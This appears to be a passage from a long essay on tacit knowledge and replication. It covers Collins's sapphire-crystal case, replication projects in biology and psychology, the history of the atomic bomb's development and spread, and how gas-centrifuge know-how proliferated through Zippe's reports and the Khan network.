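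Members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow in the summer of 1998, and a Moscow physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. They achieved no high reading in either place, but the Glasgow group came away convinced. The group then spent three weeks on a piece of sapphire that Checkhov had left behind, trying 20 different ways of suspending it, and never got a reading above 20 million. When they wrote to Moscow for advice, Checkhov checked the laboratory's notebooks and replied that the piece was not as good as he had told them.

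In many fields that reply would have ended the collaboration, but the Glasgow team continued to trust Checkhov. Their leader explained that when Checkhov worked at the apparatus, he would predict which changes would improve the reading and which would make it worse, and he was right. This was good evidence of his competence, although it could not show that anyone had measured a Q of 400 million. In June 1999 he came back with another crystal, and after a week of long days the group measured a Q above 100 million. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, which is strong evidence against the idea that only special Russian crystals would work. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

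Much of what Checkhov taught the Glasgow physicists sounds trivial. He hung the crystal from a very short loop of fine silk, where they had used longer suspensions of steel piano wire. The silk needed a little grease, which he sometimes added by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He saved the best vacuum for the final measurement, which halved the pumping time before each trial run. Above all, he kept making tiny adjustments for days, when the Glasgow physicists would have accepted the reading they had by lunchtime.

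Some of this was already in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film, "e.g., pork fat", where the thread touched the crystal, and one of its diagrams showed a very short suspension. But a reader could easily assume the diagram was not to scale, and there are no words for the right amount of fat.

Collins regards the growth of trust as essential to passing on the skill. This seems right in the Glasgow case, since a group that doubted the result would probably have stopped after the failures of early 1999. But trust isn't a general requirement. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently repeated the Russian result with a tungsten wire. The twenty-year gap also exaggerates the difficulty, because Collins refers to only "some years of effort" in the West and attributes only part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, without estimating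 how much.

### What later replicators needed from the authors

Since then, researchers in several fields have systematically tried to repeat published experiments and recorded what they had to ask the original authors. The largest such record comes from cancer biology. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. They could not design a complete protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original authors for clarification. They needed only a few details for 17 experiments, but moderate to extreme clarification for 99. The original authors were very or extremely helpful with 41 per cent of the experiments, and gave no help or did not reply for 32 per cent. The project completed 50 of the 193 experiments.

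The other 143 may still have been repeatable from print. The project aimed to match the original procedures closely and to plan its sample sizes from the original data, which it often couldn't get. A laboratory that simply wanted the effect could have guessed more freely. Most of the missing information was also ordinary detail that authors could have written down, such as catalogue numbers, the density of cells in a dish, or how many cells to inject into a mouse.

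Psychologists have had a similar experience. *Replication After Collins* (Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) followed 16 Dutch-funded replication projects. Most of the researchers initially expected just to follow the original procedure, but many then had to consult its authors. One thought the paper she was replicating was unusually thorough, but still could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. The teams responded by documenting their own work in great detail. However, a manager who ran several replications across many laboratories found that even new protocols written to be shared had to be explained by message or video call.

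Some of the skills in these projects were more like those needed to build a laser. One assistant imitated her supervisor and practised until she could be cold enough to put participants under stress. Another had to get a feel for an eye-tracking device. An engineer quoted in *What helps and hinders reproducible research*, an interview study across several disciplines, described learning from experience how hard to pull a material and when to release it.

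Psychologists also have no equivalent of the smoking target that showed Collins whether a laser worked. When a replication fails, the replicators may have lacked some skill, or the original finding may have been a fluke. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* includes a reanalysis of a large set of psychology replications. In studies that required moderate or greater expertise, the effects measured in the replications clustered around zero, a pattern that did not appear in studies that required little. Missing skill would explain this, but so would a higher rate of false original findings in the more demanding studies, and the author treats the result as preliminary.

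When nobody from the original work is left to ask, replicators have to rely on the published article. Scholthof, Washington and colleagues (2022), in *Practicing virology*, tried to repeat a 1934 experiment in which pepper plants shed leaves infected with tobacco mosaic virus. All five were experienced with plants or viruses, but they managed only a partial replication. The original article described the methods so briefly that they had to estimate the age of the plants from a photograph. They could not be sure their seed matched the original, because commercial varieties had changed while keeping the same names. Rubbing the virus into the leaves, as the article required, caused so much damage that they had trouble counting the spots of infection. To make the infection easier to see, they used a virus engineered to glow under ultraviolet light, a tool that did not exist in 1934.

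## The atomic bomb: what Hiroshima revealed and what it did not

Physicists who wanted to copy the TEA laser could usually telephone someone who had one. The governments that built the atomic bomb worked hard to prevent such contact, and they did not announce the bomb until 6 August 1945. After Hiroshima, people often said that the bomb's only secret was that it could be built. If so, the announcement gave other countries nearly everything they needed, and the documents that stayed classified mattered little.

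### Fear, calculation and silence before 1945

The basic idea behind the bomb was public. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938, and within months physicists in several countries knew that the process might sustain itself and release enormous energy. Few expected a bomb soon. Dennis writes that American physicists could not interest their armed services in such a weapon, and that the committee President Roosevelt set up to study uranium achieved little.

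Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany in 1933, feared that the Germans would build an atomic bomb first. Early in 1939 he asked colleagues abroad not to publish their results. A group in Paris published anyway, and in April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about a possible explosive far more powerful than any known. That summer Szilard helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt. The letter offered little evidence about Germany. It mentioned that the Germans had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines they had seized and, as Bernstein and Cassidy note in *Bomb Apologetics* (1995), that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was the son of a senior official in the German foreign ministry.

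Szilard was right that Germany had a uranium project, but wrong about where it would lead. In June 1942 its scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that they would need at least three to five years to build a bomb with the resources at hand. The government then gave up the attempt, according to the introduction to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall*, in GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents. Reed (2025), in the book review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, concludes that the Germans came nowhere close to a weapon, and blames poor coordination, low priority and limited resources, among other things. The impression of a close race still lasted. *Bad history meets bad journalism* (2015) reproduces a New York newspaper story from two days after Hiroshima that overstated Germany's progress for dramatic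 effect.

In the earlier formula for deciding whether to start a project, Szilard's fear of a German bomb raised the value of success. A bomb that might protect a country from a German one is worth attempting even at long odds. The fear did not raise the probability of success, which someone still had to estimate.

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might be small enough for an aircraft to carry. The British government appointed a committee, code-named MAUD, to investigate. In July 1941 the committee reported that a uranium bomb was practicable, would probably be decisive in the war, and could be ready by the end of 1943. That date was about a year and a half too early, and the committee's confidence rested on calculations and small experiments. But the report addressed the question that mattered to a government at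 war, whether a bomb could be ready in time to be used.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, learned of these conclusions that summer and took them to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt approved a much larger research effort but postponed the decision about production plants. Dennis gives more of the credit to the National Academy of Sciences, whose third committee also judged that a weapon could be built within a reasonable time. This helped Bush justify the project politically. But the committee did not report until November, so the British judgement probably did more to prompt the expansion.

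A spy in London, probably the civil servant John Cairncross, passed the same findings to Moscow in the autumn of 1941. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. British physicists had crossed the Atlantic to argue for the findings in person, but the Soviet officials who held them for more than a year could not judge them and distrusted their source. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom the government chose to lead its uranium project, did not see the material until March 1943. He then reported that it indicated the problem could be solved much sooner than Soviet scientists, cut off from work abroad, had thought possible.

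Early in 1942, Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreigners had responded to a discovery about uranium that he and a colleague had published in 1940. He found no response, and he saw that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred from this alone that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort.

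His inference was correct. American journals had been holding back papers on fission since 1940, under a voluntary scheme that grew partly out of Szilard's campaign to keep the Germans from learning anything. Bostrom's point that hiding an idea can advertise its value fits the episode well. Silence was still weak evidence, because many physicists had moved to radar and other war work. Suppose Flerov began with a credence of 0.2 in a secret American bomb project, and thought such a silence 0.9 likely if there was one and 0.4 likely if there was not. Bayes' rule gives

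P(project | silence) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 0.36.

Even certainty on this point would have shown only that the Americans thought a bomb was worth pursuing, and they might have been wrong. It is also unclear how much Flerov's letter mattered, because Soviet leaders had intelligence reports as well by the time they restarted uranium research that September.

### Ten Germans hear the news

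From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and secretly recorded their conversations. Most had worked on uranium during the war. The best known was the physicist Werner Heisenberg.

Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Heisenberg did not believe it and suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. Hahn had thought a bomb would take another twenty years. At nine o'clock they all listened to the official announcement, with its details of the cost and the workforce, and gave up their doubts.

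The German scientists had had clues long before Hiroshima. Hahn told the others that what American colleagues sent him up to 1940 had shown him they were interested in the subject. That year, Weizsäcker received a letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes, the different forms of an element, at General Electric. About a year before Hiroshima, someone in the German foreign office told Heisenberg that the Americans were threatening to drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and asked whether this was possible. He answered no, "with complete conviction". Flerov had concluded much more from the absence of fission papers in journals. Heisenberg knew more physics than Flerov, but he dismissed the report because he had a firm opinion of what anyone could achieve during the war.

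The announcement showed the Germans that the Americans had succeeded. It also gave the number of people involved, and when the Germans heard it they began to work out how the Americans had obtained the material. According to Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Paul Harteck had overseen German work on separating uranium isotopes. He quickly named one of the methods the Americans had used. Weizsäcker drew a similar conclusion from his own interrogation, because his captors had shown more interest in isotope separation than in anything else.

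That night Heisenberg explained to Hahn how he thought the bomb worked. He greatly overestimated the material it needed, and Bernstein and Cassidy point out that his method, with the arithmetic done correctly, gives a mass too heavy for any bomber of the war to carry. On 14 August Heisenberg gave the group a lecture with a much better explanation and an estimate of roughly the right size.

The contrast has led to a dispute over what Heisenberg knew during the war. Samuel Goudsmit, the physicist on the Allied mission that rounded up the German scientists, wrote in 1947 that they had failed because they misunderstood the physics. The historian Paul Lawrence Rose argued in 1998 that Heisenberg had relied on the same mistaken reasoning since 1940. Bernstein and Cassidy find no convincing evidence that he had done the proper calculation before August 1945. Heisenberg himself told Hahn that he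 had "never worked it out" because he never believed anyone could get the material pure enough.

Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, defend Heisenberg against Rose. They found that his report on uranium for the German army, written in 1939 and 1940, contained the theory he needed, though scattered through a discussion of reactors. They think the crude estimate was a simplified picture for Hahn, a chemist. Mark Walker had gone further in 1989, claiming that the Germans made the same type of calculations as the Allies and reached similar conclusions. *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record* (1999), part of the dispute in *Nature*, takes Rose's side and accuses Walker of reading the documents selectively.

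The two sides disagree more about the years before Hiroshima than about the week after it. On Rose's account the news made Heisenberg correct a mistake, while on Meyer and Schwarz's it made him put together things he already knew. Both accounts imply that he had the ability all along but lacked a reason to use it. Someone who thinks nobody can obtain the material has little reason to calculate exactly how much a bomb would need. A belief that something is out of reach can therefore survive because it discourages people from doing the few days of work that might disprove it. Heisenberg did have more to go on than the knowledge that a bomb was feasible, because the internees read the newspapers eagerly from 7 August and found further clues there.

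People have also argued about the internees' motives. In the days after Hiroshima they developed a story that they had wanted only a reactor, and Weizsäcker claimed that they could have built a bomb if they had all wanted Germany to win. The journalist Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg had deliberately denied Hitler the weapon. Bernstein and Cassidy reject this, noting that Weizsäcker had proposed a bomb material to the army in 1940. Each side quotes the transcripts for support, but they are unlikely to settle the dispute. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022), the British reused the recording discs, transcribed only what interested them, and kept most of that only in English translation.

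The conversations are clearer about risk. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 the physicists would not have had "the moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, a younger member of the group, admired the Americans for risking so many millions, and thought that German physicists who spent ten billion marks and failed would have been executed. Harteck said they had known a bomb was possible in principle, but they lacked enough confidence to stake an industry, and possibly their lives, on getting one before the war ended.

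### Four years to a Soviet bomb

Soviet leaders had known since 1941 that foreign scientists thought a bomb feasible, and by the summer of 1945 they knew much more from their spy Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, the American design laboratory. That June, as MacKenzie relates, Fuchs gave a courier a detailed description of the bomb that the Americans were about to test. Despite this intelligence, the Soviet project remained small.

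On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee with first claim on the country's resources. David Holloway (1994) argues in *Stalin and the Bomb*, the standard history of the project, that Stalin had not taken the bomb seriously until the Americans used it. This is the best evidence for the saying that the only secret was that it could be done. Stalin's government already had a description of the weapon, but the demonstration changed its priorities. The end of the war with Germany had also freed people and factories, and a rival now had a weapon that the Soviet Union lacked. Hiroshima made Stalin see a bomb as both more likely to work and more valuable to have, and no one can say how much each contributed to his decision.

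The Americans then published an official account of the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had asked the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth to write it. It went on sale on 12 August, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) describes a copy that cost 35 cents. The report covered the basic physics and described the main laboratories and production sites. Smyth's stated reason for it was that citizens of a free country needed the facts to decide what to do about such weapons. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted in National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Secrecy Unveiled* (2014), can think of no other case in which a country used a superweapon and immediately published a book about how it had made the weapon.

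The Smyth Report left out most of what an engineer would want, including the design of the second bomb. It was useful because it showed which production methods the Americans had tried and which had worked. A Russian edition appeared within months. The first printing of the report included a sentence about an unexpected problem at the American reactors, which censors cut from a later printing. Soviet readers reportedly noticed the omission, just as Flerov had noticed earlier that papers on fission had stopped appearing.

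Late in 1945 Yuli Khariton, who led the work on the Soviet bomb itself, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's papers. They had begun a design of their own but decided it was safer to copy the American one. When Khariton asked for 70 people, officials wondered why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. He later maintained that the papers "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. They also had trouble with manufacturing, which the scientists knew little about, and in 1948 the government sent an experienced mechanical engineer to take charge of it. Meanwhile, the country had to find uranium, build reactors and train people to run them. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

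Khariton had reasons to play down the spies, since credit for the bomb was a matter of pride, but others don't put their contribution much higher. Holloway estimates that espionage saved one or two years. An American congressional committee concluded in 1951 that the spies had saved at least eighteen months. That same year, the Soviet scientists successfully tested their own design, which they had put aside in favour of the copy, so it seems plausible that without Fuchs's papers their first test would have come at about that date.

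Even this may overstate what the description of the bomb was worth. The design work and the production of material went on side by side, so the date of the test depended on whichever took longer:

time to first test = max(time to design, time to produce the material).

Fuchs's papers could have brought the Soviet test forward only if designing the bomb would otherwise have taken longer than producing the material for it, or if the papers helped with production too. Suppose production took four years, and design would have taken three and a half years without Fuchs and two and a half with him. The test would have come after four years in either case. Soviet agents did send information about reactors and uranium plants, so the spies may have saved time on production.

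MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi compare the Soviet project with later ones. The table uses their dates and counts each project from when the country committed itself to it.

| Country | Help from earlier programmes | Commitment and first test | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Fuchs's papers, the Smyth Report | 1945–1949 | 4 |
| Britain | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos | 1947–1952 | 5 |
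| France | Scientists who had worked on wartime production, but not on bomb design | 1954–1960 | 6 |
| China | Soviet training and equipment, and some design data | 1955–1964 | 9 |

All four took longer than the Americans, who had not known whether a bomb would work. The British delay is the most surprising, because Britain had experienced people as well as the knowledge that a bomb was feasible. More than twenty scientists had come home from Los Alamos, and they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating most of the work done there. In 1944 planners had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers. The returning scientists could list the parts of the bomb, but none of them had worked on every part, and they often did not know how to make a particular part.

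The American success may still have helped these countries. None of them spent on the scale of the United States, and British departments were slow to release skilled staff to the project. Knowing which method works can also save money without saving time. Suppose there are four ways to produce a material, each of which takes three years and costs $500 million, and only one works. A pioneer in a hurry would try all four at once and pay $2 billion, while a follower who knew the right one would pay $500 million and still need three years. Khariton's team saved in this way. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that Fuchs's information and the Smyth Report gave the team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel than the Americans had.

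By 1949 people knew that an atomic bomb was possible, but many in France thought only a superpower could build one. The British test of 1952 weakened that belief, and two years later the French government committed itself to building a bomb. Many Cherokees had similarly doubted that their own people could develop writing before Sequoyah did it.

The saying therefore explains why governments started bomb programs better than it explains how they finished them. Groves made the opposite mistake when he thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years, partly because he believed it had little good uranium. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

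### Three physicists and a library

The Soviet, British and Chinese projects all had some help from people or papers inside an earlier programme. In 1964 Lawrence Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, set out to learn what physicists could do without such help. Officials at the time worried about the "Nth country", the next unidentified state to seek a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, has published the main records of the laboratory's Nth Country Experiment.

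Livermore chose two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. Their task was to design a weapon that would give a small country real influence in its foreign relations. They could use the laboratory's computers, but their only sources were open publications. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because the organisers feared that a raised eyebrow might reveal that they were on the right track.

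The project took three years instead of the one the laboratory had expected, though the physicists worked part-time and put in about three person-years in total. They chose the harder of the two wartime types of bomb, partly because the problem appealed to them. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that an actual government might have cared more about quick results. The physicists had a first complete design by the end of 1965. In April 1967 they submitted the final one for a "hypothetical test", in which Livermore's staff calculated what the bomb would do.

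Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing officials around the country before anyone told them the result. According to Dobson, James Frank, a senior weapons designer, finally said that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. A State Department notice announcing one of the briefings described the design as workable.

*Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that censors had removed nearly everything in the official summary that bears on whether the design would work. The surviving fragments of the laboratory's critique are unfavourable. The reviewers' calculations disagreed with some of the physicists' numbers, and the reviewers thought the physicists were too confident in their estimate of the explosion's force. Frank's comment reached the public through Dobson's recollection decades later.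 Wellerstein guessed that the device would have produced a much smaller explosion than the physicists expected.

The documents that the National Security Archive posted in January 2025 change this picture a little. The summary report had been available since the 1990s, but a second report, on the briefings that followed the experiment, was newly declassified, with most of its text blacked out. According to this report, Frank told officials that the experiment had been a success. No such statement by an expert at the time had been available before, but Frank had helped to run the project. He may also have meant only that the design was credible, which is compatible with both an error in the predicted force and the reviewers' criticism.

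Frank suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. He also doubted that a few stolen pages could make a bomb programme succeed, because understanding is much harder to transfer than blueprints.

Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden compared themselves with the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, who had more people and some of the world's best physicists. Their advantages were "knowing that a bomb could be built" and two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. A fairer test of feasibility knowledge alone would have given a second team only the books available in 1941 and the news of Hiroshima.

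The three physicists also had only to persuade reviewers that their design would work, not build it, whereas the builders of a TEA laser had to make it burn things. A small country would also have needed facilities to produce the material. According to an appendix to the report, these would have cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, and needed a staff of several hundred. Livermore's own history shows that a convincing design can still fail when tested. Dennis recounts that when the laboratory was new, its designers had access to all of Los Alamos's written knowledge, yet their first two test devices failed. They were trying novel designs, so a plain copy might have worked.

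### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

In a 1995 article, MacKenzie and Spinardi use such failures to argue that nuclear weapons might be uninvented, although most people assume this is impossible because the knowledge is permanently in print. If building the weapons also depends on tacit knowledge, that part can die with its holders. They suggest that after a break of perhaps two generations in design and production, a country could not simply copy the old weapons from surviving drawings and samples, but would have to reinvent them.

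MacKenzie and Spinardi rely partly on the projects compared above and partly on Los Alamos itself. In an article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that even the best computer models only approximate a real explosion, and that learning to judge the difference took years of work with experienced colleagues and exposure to actual tests.

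These witnesses had an interest in the answer, because many opposed a ban on testing and cited the need for hands-on judgement as an argument against it. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but add that neither the minority who favoured a ban nor the laboratories' computer specialists denied the role of tacit knowledge. More significantly, they concede that a country starting again would know from history roughly how hard the task is, and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional weapons. They also cannot rule out a simpler route to a crude bomb. The country would also know that a bomb can be built, and no break in production would erase that knowledge. On their own account, then, uninventing the bomb would only make it slow and expensive to build again, and only while other industries did not keep the relevant skills alive.

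*Repairing credibility* (Sims and Henke, 2012) describes how American laboratories tried to keep weapons expertise credible after the country stopped test explosions in 1992, with computer simulation and smaller experiments taking over much of the role of full tests. This is a serious objection to the view that skill simply fades once practice stops, because institutions notice the danger and adapt. It does not refute MacKenzie and Spinardi, who were writing about a much longer break, without well-funded laboratories working to prevent the loss. A laboratory's experts can also remain credible after losing some of the skills they once had.

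Some of that knowledge did disappear. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish a warhead. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that nearly all the experts had left or retired. Recovering the process took years, and the difficulties delayed the refurbishment by about a year and added $69 million to its cost. Even when workers followed the old method, the product was faulty. Los Alamos scientists eventually traced the fault to a missing impurity, which the old raw material had contained and modern suppliers removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the product depended on it.

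## The gas centrifuge: a wrong belief that it could not work, and the man who corrected it

The people who struggled to make Fogbank again knew that it could be made, because their predecessors had made it. American officials had no such knowledge about the gas centrifuge. They had paid for a serious attempt that failed, and for more than a decade they treated the technology as a dead end, although it was workable.

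A gas centrifuge spins a uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter isotope, which can fuel reactors or bombs, from the heavier one. Time's *Atoms at Retail* called it "a sort of souped-up cream separator".

### One laboratory's failure

The American bomb programme initially favoured the centrifuge. In 1941 Jesse Beams, a University of Virginia physicist who specialised in high-speed devices, used one to separate uranium isotopes, the first time anyone is known to have done so, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the centrifuge was allotted nearly four times as much money that year as gaseous diffusion, a rival method that nobody had tried. The Manhattan Project hedged by pursuing several methods at once, but it usually gave each method to a single laboratory under one eminent scientist. It gave all the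 centrifuge work to Beams, who could not make the machines reliable enough, and the project dropped them in 1944.

This was a defensible wartime decision, because the project's leaders had to judge whether Beams's machines would be ready in time, and they had other methods. After the war, however, Americans took the failure as evidence against centrifuges in general. Kemp (2009), in *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*, describes the technology as still immature when the United States abandoned it. Officials then decided that it was not a viable alternative to the diffusion plants they already had. They must have known that a centrifuge could separate isotopes, since Beams had done it, but they doubted that it could do so reliably and cheaply enough to be worthwhile, and that doubt turned out to be wrong.

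How far a run of failures should lower confidence depends on how different the attempts were. Suppose, with invented numbers, that officials start with a credence of 0.5 that a reliable centrifuge is possible. If it is, each design has an independent 0.3 chance of being sound, and a sound design always works. Five laboratories that fail with five different designs should bring the credence down to

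0.7⁵ / (0.7⁵ + 1) ≈ 0.14.

If one laboratory fails five times with the same design, the last four failures add nothing, and the credence should fall only to

0.7 / (0.7 + 1) ≈ 0.41.

Beams tried more than one design, so the second case is an exaggeration. But officials who counted each year of his work as an independent attempt would have become far too pessimistic.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), goes further in an article that Wellerstein discusses. He argues that the engineering solutions that later made the centrifuge work all predated the Manhattan Project, and that most dated from around 1900. He thinks the wartime programme failed because of "a preliminary design that was never developed to its fullest possible extent", not because manufacturing was too primitive. Wellerstein calls this a bold conclusion, and it does benefit from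 hindsight. The solutions may all have existed, but someone still had to work out which ones a centrifuge needed. The group that eventually did so took about seven years, longer than the United States was at war. A second American laboratory might therefore also have failed to finish before the war ended, though it would have had plenty of time afterwards.

### What the prisoners carried home

That group worked in the Soviet Union. At the end of the war the Soviet authorities collected scientists, equipment and whole laboratories from Germany, Austria and Czechoslovakia. In the summer of 1946 Manfred von Ardenne, a German physicist who ran one of the new institutes, got an Austrian named Gernot Zippe out of a detention camp. Zippe joined a centrifuge group led by the German physicist Max Steenbeck.

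The American work had discouraged the Americans, but it gave the prisoners and their Soviet colleagues a starting point. Kemp writes in a chapter of *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), edited by Henry Sokolski, that by 1953 they had turned the unsuccessful American design into a very successful machine. Broad (2004), in *Who Invented the Centrifuge?*, writes that there was "no breakthrough, no eureka, no flash of insight", only gradual advances.

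The Soviet Union let the prisoners go in 1956. American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe that summer, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. In 1957 the principles of the machine reached three countries. American officials interviewed one of the former prisoners, West Germany hired two of them to build centrifuges, and Dutch designers met one at a conference and learned the basic concepts in a long discussion. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Zippe did not realise how advanced the Soviet team's designs were until he attended a conference that year.

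A conversation helped the Dutch so much partly because they were already designing centrifuges and knew what to ask. The Americans wanted more than a description, so in 1958 they commissioned Zippe to reproduce the Soviet machine, which he did at the University of Virginia, working with Beams.

Even this did not fully change their minds. The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of American nuclear work, treated its own centrifuge research as secret. Yet between 1958 and 1960 the government released the reports Zippe wrote under his contract. Kemp says this was because officials doubted the Soviet design's potential and because it was inconvenient to classify a foreigner's work. The mistaken belief that had kept the United States from developing the centrifuge therefore also weakened the case for keeping one secret.

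American intelligence had a good account of the machine from the people who had built it, but it also missed the obvious conclusion and routinely judged that the Soviet Union had no centrifuges. The first large Soviet plant had opened in 1957, and the Americans found out about 34 years later, when the Russians told them.

### Secrecy after the fact

In 1960 officials in Washington became concerned that centrifuges could help more countries build nuclear weapons. John McCone, the commission's chairman, warned people not to "minimize the potential importance of this process", because a centrifuge plant would be small and hard to notice. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee said that recent advances had brought weapons material "within the reach of not just a few but of many nations". American delegations visited every centrifuge programme in the West to ask that the work be classified, and all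 agreed.

By then the reports were in libraries around the world. Another problem, Wellerstein points out, was that non-Americans had made the key advances outside the United States. Researchers in America now needed a security clearance to work on centrifuges, while those in Europe faced fewer restrictions. The alarm may also have done harm. When a senator announces that a method could give many countries the bomb, governments that had never heard of it have a reason to look it up. This is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, although no one seems to have measured its effect.

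Within a decade of the clampdown, nine countries had successful programmes. Israel and France began around 1960, China in 1961 and Australia in 1965. Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil followed in the 1970s. Kemp writes that almost all of them based their research on the reports the American government had released.

This looks very different from the TEA laser, which nobody in Collins's study managed to build from written sources alone. Zippe's reports are probably part of the reason, since he was under contract to reproduce a machine and record how he did it. The readers' circumstances also differed, because a government with a secret programme had to keep working from the reports and its own experiments, and had the means to do so for years.

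The reports were one cause among several. Many of these countries depended on the United States or the Soviet Union for reactor fuel and wanted to make their own. The case for self-sufficiency grew stronger in 1973, when the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared it could not meet demand. Kemp thinks that many, if not most, of the new programmes also had a military motive, since centrifuges would give a country the option of building a bomb. Some of the programmes might have begun without the reports, though later or more slowly.

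### Kemp's count of twenty countries

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, used this history to question a central assumption of nuclear policy, that most countries cannot build the bomb unless someone sells them the equipment. He drew on the record of twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British assessments. He also spoke to the technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran, according to his *3 Questions* interview with MIT News.

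In his chapter in Sokolski's volume, Kemp classifies twenty countries that acquired centrifuges by the kind of machine they started with and whether they had foreign help. Seventeen began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively cover. Fourteen developed such machines without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. Summaries of the journal article differ slightly on this last figure. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) also gives fourteen, while Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, gives thirteen. Among the programmes whose dates Kemp knew, those without foreign help took about 25 months on average to get a basic centrifuge ready for production. The slowest, in Australia, had only a handful of staff and took almost six years.

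Kemp concludes from this that technology stopped being a real barrier in the 1970s and 1980s, and that nearly any country could now probably build simple centrifuges. He therefore thinks that controls on supply are much weaker than governments assume, and that policy should concentrate on why states want the bomb. Most of the countries that developed centrifuges and could then have built a bomb, such as Italy and Sweden, chose not to. Kemp doesn't propose abolishing controls. According to Nextgov, he thinks they still hold back high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a weapon. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), describes them as a hurdle that slows a country down.

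"Without foreign assistance" here means without foreign engineers and suppliers. Most of these countries had Zippe's reports, which gave them a written method and the knowledge that the machine worked. Kemp also treats the early British programme as independent, although he says that the United States deliberately passed the technology to Britain in 1960. A stricter definition would give a number lower than 14.

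A more serious limitation is that the sample consists of countries that succeeded, so it cannot give the odds for a country that tries. A small secret project that failed and closed might have left no trace. If there were ten of these, the success rate for unaided attempts would be 14 in 24, or 58 per cent. Kemp says a country might fail because it does not know how to run a research and development programme, and he thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, fell short for this reason. No report or drawing can supply that ability, and it may be scarcer than the engineering skill.

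### What the Khan network delivered

Many specialists read the same history differently. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2003 presentation from the Washington-based Institute for Science and International Security, says that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea "did not have the indigenous abilities to make gas centrifuges" and relied on illicit foreign purchases. If so, cutting off foreign suppliers matters a great deal.

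The best-known supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the uranium-enrichment company that Britain, Germany and the Netherlands had set up. In 1974 he got access to classified centrifuge designs, and the following year he left for Pakistan with design information and details of suppliers. Pakistan used centrifuges to make the material for its first bomb. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Investigators could trace the connections because, as The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* explains, a centrifuge's characteristics can be as distinctive as fingerprints.

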